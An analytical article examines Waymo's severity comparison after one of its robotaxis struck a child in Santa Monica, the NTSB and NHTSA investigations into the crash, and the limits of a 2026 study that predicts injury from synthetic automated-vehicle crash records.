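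### The Santa Monica collision

After one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, Waymo published a severity comparison, which developers rarely do for real crashes. Waymo said its car hit her at under 6 mph and an attentive driver would have hit her at 14 mph, a figure it attributes to its peer-reviewed model, apparently NIEON.

If so, the imaginary driver also approaches at 17 mph, and the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes almost entirely from when the braking starts. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human would have started braking 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds at that speed, which is a plausible advantage for a computer.

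A small change in approach speed would have mattered just as much. The table applies the same braking and the same 0.3-second difference to slower approaches, assuming that the girl appears at the same distance from the car:

| Approach speed | Impact speed, Waymo car | Impact speed, attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | 6 mph |
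| 12 mph | Stops | 2 mph |

By rough estimates from rounded speeds, a human driver approaching at 13 mph would have hit her no harder than the Waymo car did, and the Waymo car would not have hit her if it had approached at 15 mph. Waymo's comparison therefore depends heavily on giving both drivers the same approach speed.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route, and would not have needed a panic stop. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the car. The Robot Report also noted that the 14 mph figure is hard to verify without the video.

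In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who also criticised Waymo's recent record on sharing data, pointed out that its cars obey speed limits in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. An average driver might therefore have done worse than NIEON, though a cautious one might have avoided the collision.

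Waymo answers that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard, and hit her much more slowly than an attentive person would have. This addresses how the car responded to the emergency, but not Koopman's point about how it approached the scene. The NIEON paper separates the two and states that the model evaluates only the response.

The girl's injuries are of little help in checking either severity estimate. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives an average adult a 3% risk of serious injury at 6 mph and 9% at 14 mph. Its data exclude children, but if her risks were at all similar, she would most likely have escaped serious injury at either speed. Accounts of her injuries also differ. The NTSB lists minor injuries that needed no ambulance, while Axios reports that the police mentioned no injuries.

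### The federal investigations

According to preliminary findings the NTSB published on 3 March 2026, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The Waymo car was within the limit at impact, but it had only just left the slower zone, because a car travelling at 17 mph covers 40 feet in less than two seconds.

Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* says the NTSB concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the agency's preliminary findings contain no such conclusion. In September 2026, the NTSB's page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and gave no probable cause.

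NHTSA's separate investigation, opened on 28 January, covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It will examine how the software is meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, whether it keeps to the posted limits, and what the car did after the impact. The agency later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines the speed limit in them. The space for that answer appears to be blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

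The investigations could assess the approach speed, which the 14 mph comparison doesn't do. NHTSA's question about appropriate caution concerns the seconds before the girl appeared, when slowing by 2 mph might have prevented the collision.

### Predicting injury from automated-vehicle crash reports

US companies have to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, so researchers can also look for patterns across many of them. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, used the reports from July 2021 to June 2025. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they had 1,477 crashes:

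| Highest reported injury | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,336 | 90.45% |
| Minor | 109 | 7.38% |
| Moderate, serious or fatal | 32 | 2.17% |

The researchers had to combine the three worst grades because there were so few cases, so a model trained on this table can't distinguish a moderate injury from a death. The grades are also based on confirmed or alleged injuries in company reports, not AIS scores.

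The 14 inputs include the type of road, the weather, the other party and what each was doing before the crash. They omit impact speed, delta-v and the angle of impact, for which the closest substitute is the posted speed limit. In 54% of the crashes the automated vehicle was stopped or parked, so it had no evasive action to choose.

A curve based on impact speed would also give wrong estimates for some crashes. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, causing moderate injuries, as KQED reports from the federal record. A planner that uses only speed would assign almost no risk to such a contact.

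To make up for the shortage of severe crashes, Li and colleagues trained a generator to produce artificial crash records. Each training set had about 22 real crashes with a moderate or worse injury, and their formula adds about 120 artificial ones. An artificial record may be labeled severe but look like a mild crash, and a model trained on it will learn the wrong boundary between the two.

Li and colleagues therefore screened the artificial records, using several models trained only on real crashes to score how well each record fitted its label, and a further measure to check how close it was to real crashes. The best version of the screening raised balanced accuracy (the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, averaged across classes) from 0.358 to 0.377, compared with 0.333 for guessing. Overall accuracy was 87.4%, below the 90% that a program would get by always predicting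 no injury.

The published averages imply that the model identified practically none of the moderate or worse injuries, with or without screening. It identified 17.6% of the minor injuries and, given the overall accuracy, must have identified about 95% of the crashes without injury. These two figures already account for the whole balanced accuracy. The posted speed limit had the most influence on the model's estimates of the risk of a moderate or worse injury. That is plausible, but a model that can't identify these crashes is weak evidence about what causes them.

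Screening can't add information that the real crashes lack. The models that screened the artificial records had learned about severe crashes from the same 22 or so examples, so they might reject a realistic crash unlike any of them and accept an unrealistic one that resembled them. Even after screening, only about 10% of the real crashes most similar to an artificial severe one involved a moderate or worse injury.

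Artificial records can also worsen calibration. By the researchers' formula, they raise the share of moderate or worse injuries in the training set from about 2% to about 11%, so a model that learns these proportions will overstate the risk unless someone corrects its probabilities afterwards. Li and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they tested the model only on real crashes. A test set with artificial crashes would partly measure how well the model had learned the generator's patterns.
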